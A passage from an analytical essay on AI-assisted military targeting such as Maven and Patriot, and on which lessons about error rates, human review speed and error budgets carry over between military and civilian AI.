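Accepted risk can vary even within one weapon. According to Brookings, Patriot crews may now engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars. That seems reasonable because missiles leave less time to decide, but the rule works only if the system classifies the object correctly. In 2003 it misclassified the British Tornado as a radar-homing missile. An insurer that fast-tracks small, routine claims likewise depends on correct sorting.

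### Errors without a denominator

Calculating an error rate requires the number of errors and the number of uses. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes aided by Maven's algorithms in the wars in Iraq and Syria is still classified. For Iran, there is a total but no count of errors. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The White House said all of them were legitimate, although journalists reported the destruction of civilian facilities. Nothing published shows whether 13 of those strikes hit the wrong target, an error rate of about 0.1%, or 130 did, a rate of about 1%, or how many of the errors involved AI.

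Judging whether Maven has made errors rarer also requires knowing the error rate before it was used. American forces made terrible mistakes before Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) mentions the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026). These cases show that such errors can happen without AI, but not how common they were.

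Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars and says the cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though single accidents ended Uber's programme and Cruise's service in San Francisco. Researchers can test this claim by dividing crashes by the distance driven, but the public has no equivalent figures for military strikes.

The Pentagon has become less able to investigate and record civilian harm. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped its database of civilian-harm records. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

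This problem is milder in civilian AI. The AI Incident Database does not show how common each kind of failure is, as Hoffmann warns. But many companies keep records of ordinary use, and a court or regulator may be able to obtain them.

Engineers can learn from a single failure if somebody works out how it happened, as auditors did when they traced the Dhahran failure to a clock error. But they need a failure rate to decide whether a system is safe enough to use, or whether an extra reviewer would prevent enough mistakes to justify the cost.

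### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from war | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age and source of the data behind a recommendation | Yes | Civilian organisations also act on old files |
| Decide whether the buyer or the supplier must check the data | Yes | Civilian buyers also run one firm's software on another's records |
| Record how long reviewers take and how often they reject a recommendation | Yes | Rushed approval looks similar whatever people are approving |
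| Compare a model's confidence with its accuracy where people will use it | Yes | Civilian models also meet unfamiliar conditions |
| Expect people to deceive the system | With changes | Civilian opponents are usually weaker, and defenders can share more of what they learn |
| Wait or move closer when unsure | With changes | Waiting can endanger a patient or passenger |
| Do the checking before the rush | With changes | This suits lists and rules, but nobody can review an emergency patient in advance |
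| Let a machine finish its task after losing contact | No | Jamming makes this useful in war, but a civilian drone can usually land or turn back |
| Adopt the accuracy figures measured in combat | No | They depend on the sensors, terrain and camouflage |
| Adopt the level of error a commander accepts | No | Civilians have no military advantage to weigh against the harm |

The advice to wait comes from a 2019 report by Larry Lewis, which Brookings summarises. Lewis argues that armed forces should shift more of the risk to machines. An uncrewed aircraft can hold its fire or fly closer to check whether a threat is real, because no crew would die if it were lost. A delivery robot could similarly stop whenever it was unsure, but a self-driving car that stopped on a motorway might put its passengers in more danger.

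The lessons from war that carry over most easily are also the ones civilians are most likely to know already, because they concern problems common to many kinds of software and organisation. The subjects armies know best, such as drone navigation under jamming, are less useful to most civilian developers.

Usage logs from the Iran campaign could be an exception. Few civilian organisations ask people to approve so many life-and-death recommendations in so little time, and no researcher could ethically recreate those conditions. If the logs record when reviewers looked at the evidence and which bad recommendations they rejected, researchers might be able to estimate how fast recommendations can come before human review stops working. A hospital could not apply that figure directly, but could look for a similar limit in its own records.

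### Lessons from civilians to the armed forces

Knowledge about software also passes from civilians to the military, and more easily, since technology companies can publish much of what they learn and often want military customers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the Army's 18th Airborne Corps as a success of this kind. The corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to its targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend that other units consider the corps' approach, in which soldiers and software engineers develop the system together, and that support teams bring in lessons from industry.

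Bellotti wanted the military to learn from civilian failures as well. Amazon automated its warehouses partly to make them safer, but some of them had injury rates five times the industry average. The robots reduced accidents with moving goods but raised the pace of work beyond what workers' bodies could stand. Bellotti drew this lesson five years before Minab, and it closely resembles Defense One's complaint that Maven made targeting too fast for people to validate.

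Bellotti suggests an "error budget", a limit set in advance on how many errors a process is allowed in a given period. At 1,000 targets a day, a process that was right 99% of the time would still produce ten daily mistakes, and setting a budget would require a commander to decide openly whether that was acceptable. Bellotti also describes how Google deliberately causes failures in its internal services so that the teams relying on them do not assume they always work. An army could do something similar in exercises by adding known bad targets to a list and counting how many the reviewers catch.

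Bellotti worked for Rebellion Defense, which sells software to national security customers, and so had a commercial reason to argue that the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's experience. The advice is still plausible, and some of it matches what Hawley learned from Patriot crews. Bellotti warns that if AI replaces junior analysts, nobody will acquire the judgement that senior analysts need to overrule it. Bellotti's article uses a computer's clock as its example of a component so reliable that programmers do not prepare for its failure, but does not mention Dhahran.

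The armed forces seem to have adopted methods for building software quickly more readily than methods for limiting its errors. Every US combatant command had licences for Maven by early 2026, but nobody has published an error budget for it. However, Brookings reports that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center awarded 79 vendors contracts worth up to $15 million each to develop test and evaluation technology.

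Lessons that reach the military can also fail to spread within it. CSIS cites an April 2025 GAO report on the Pentagon's effort to connect the command systems of its services. The auditors found duplicated work, restrictive data rules and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned".
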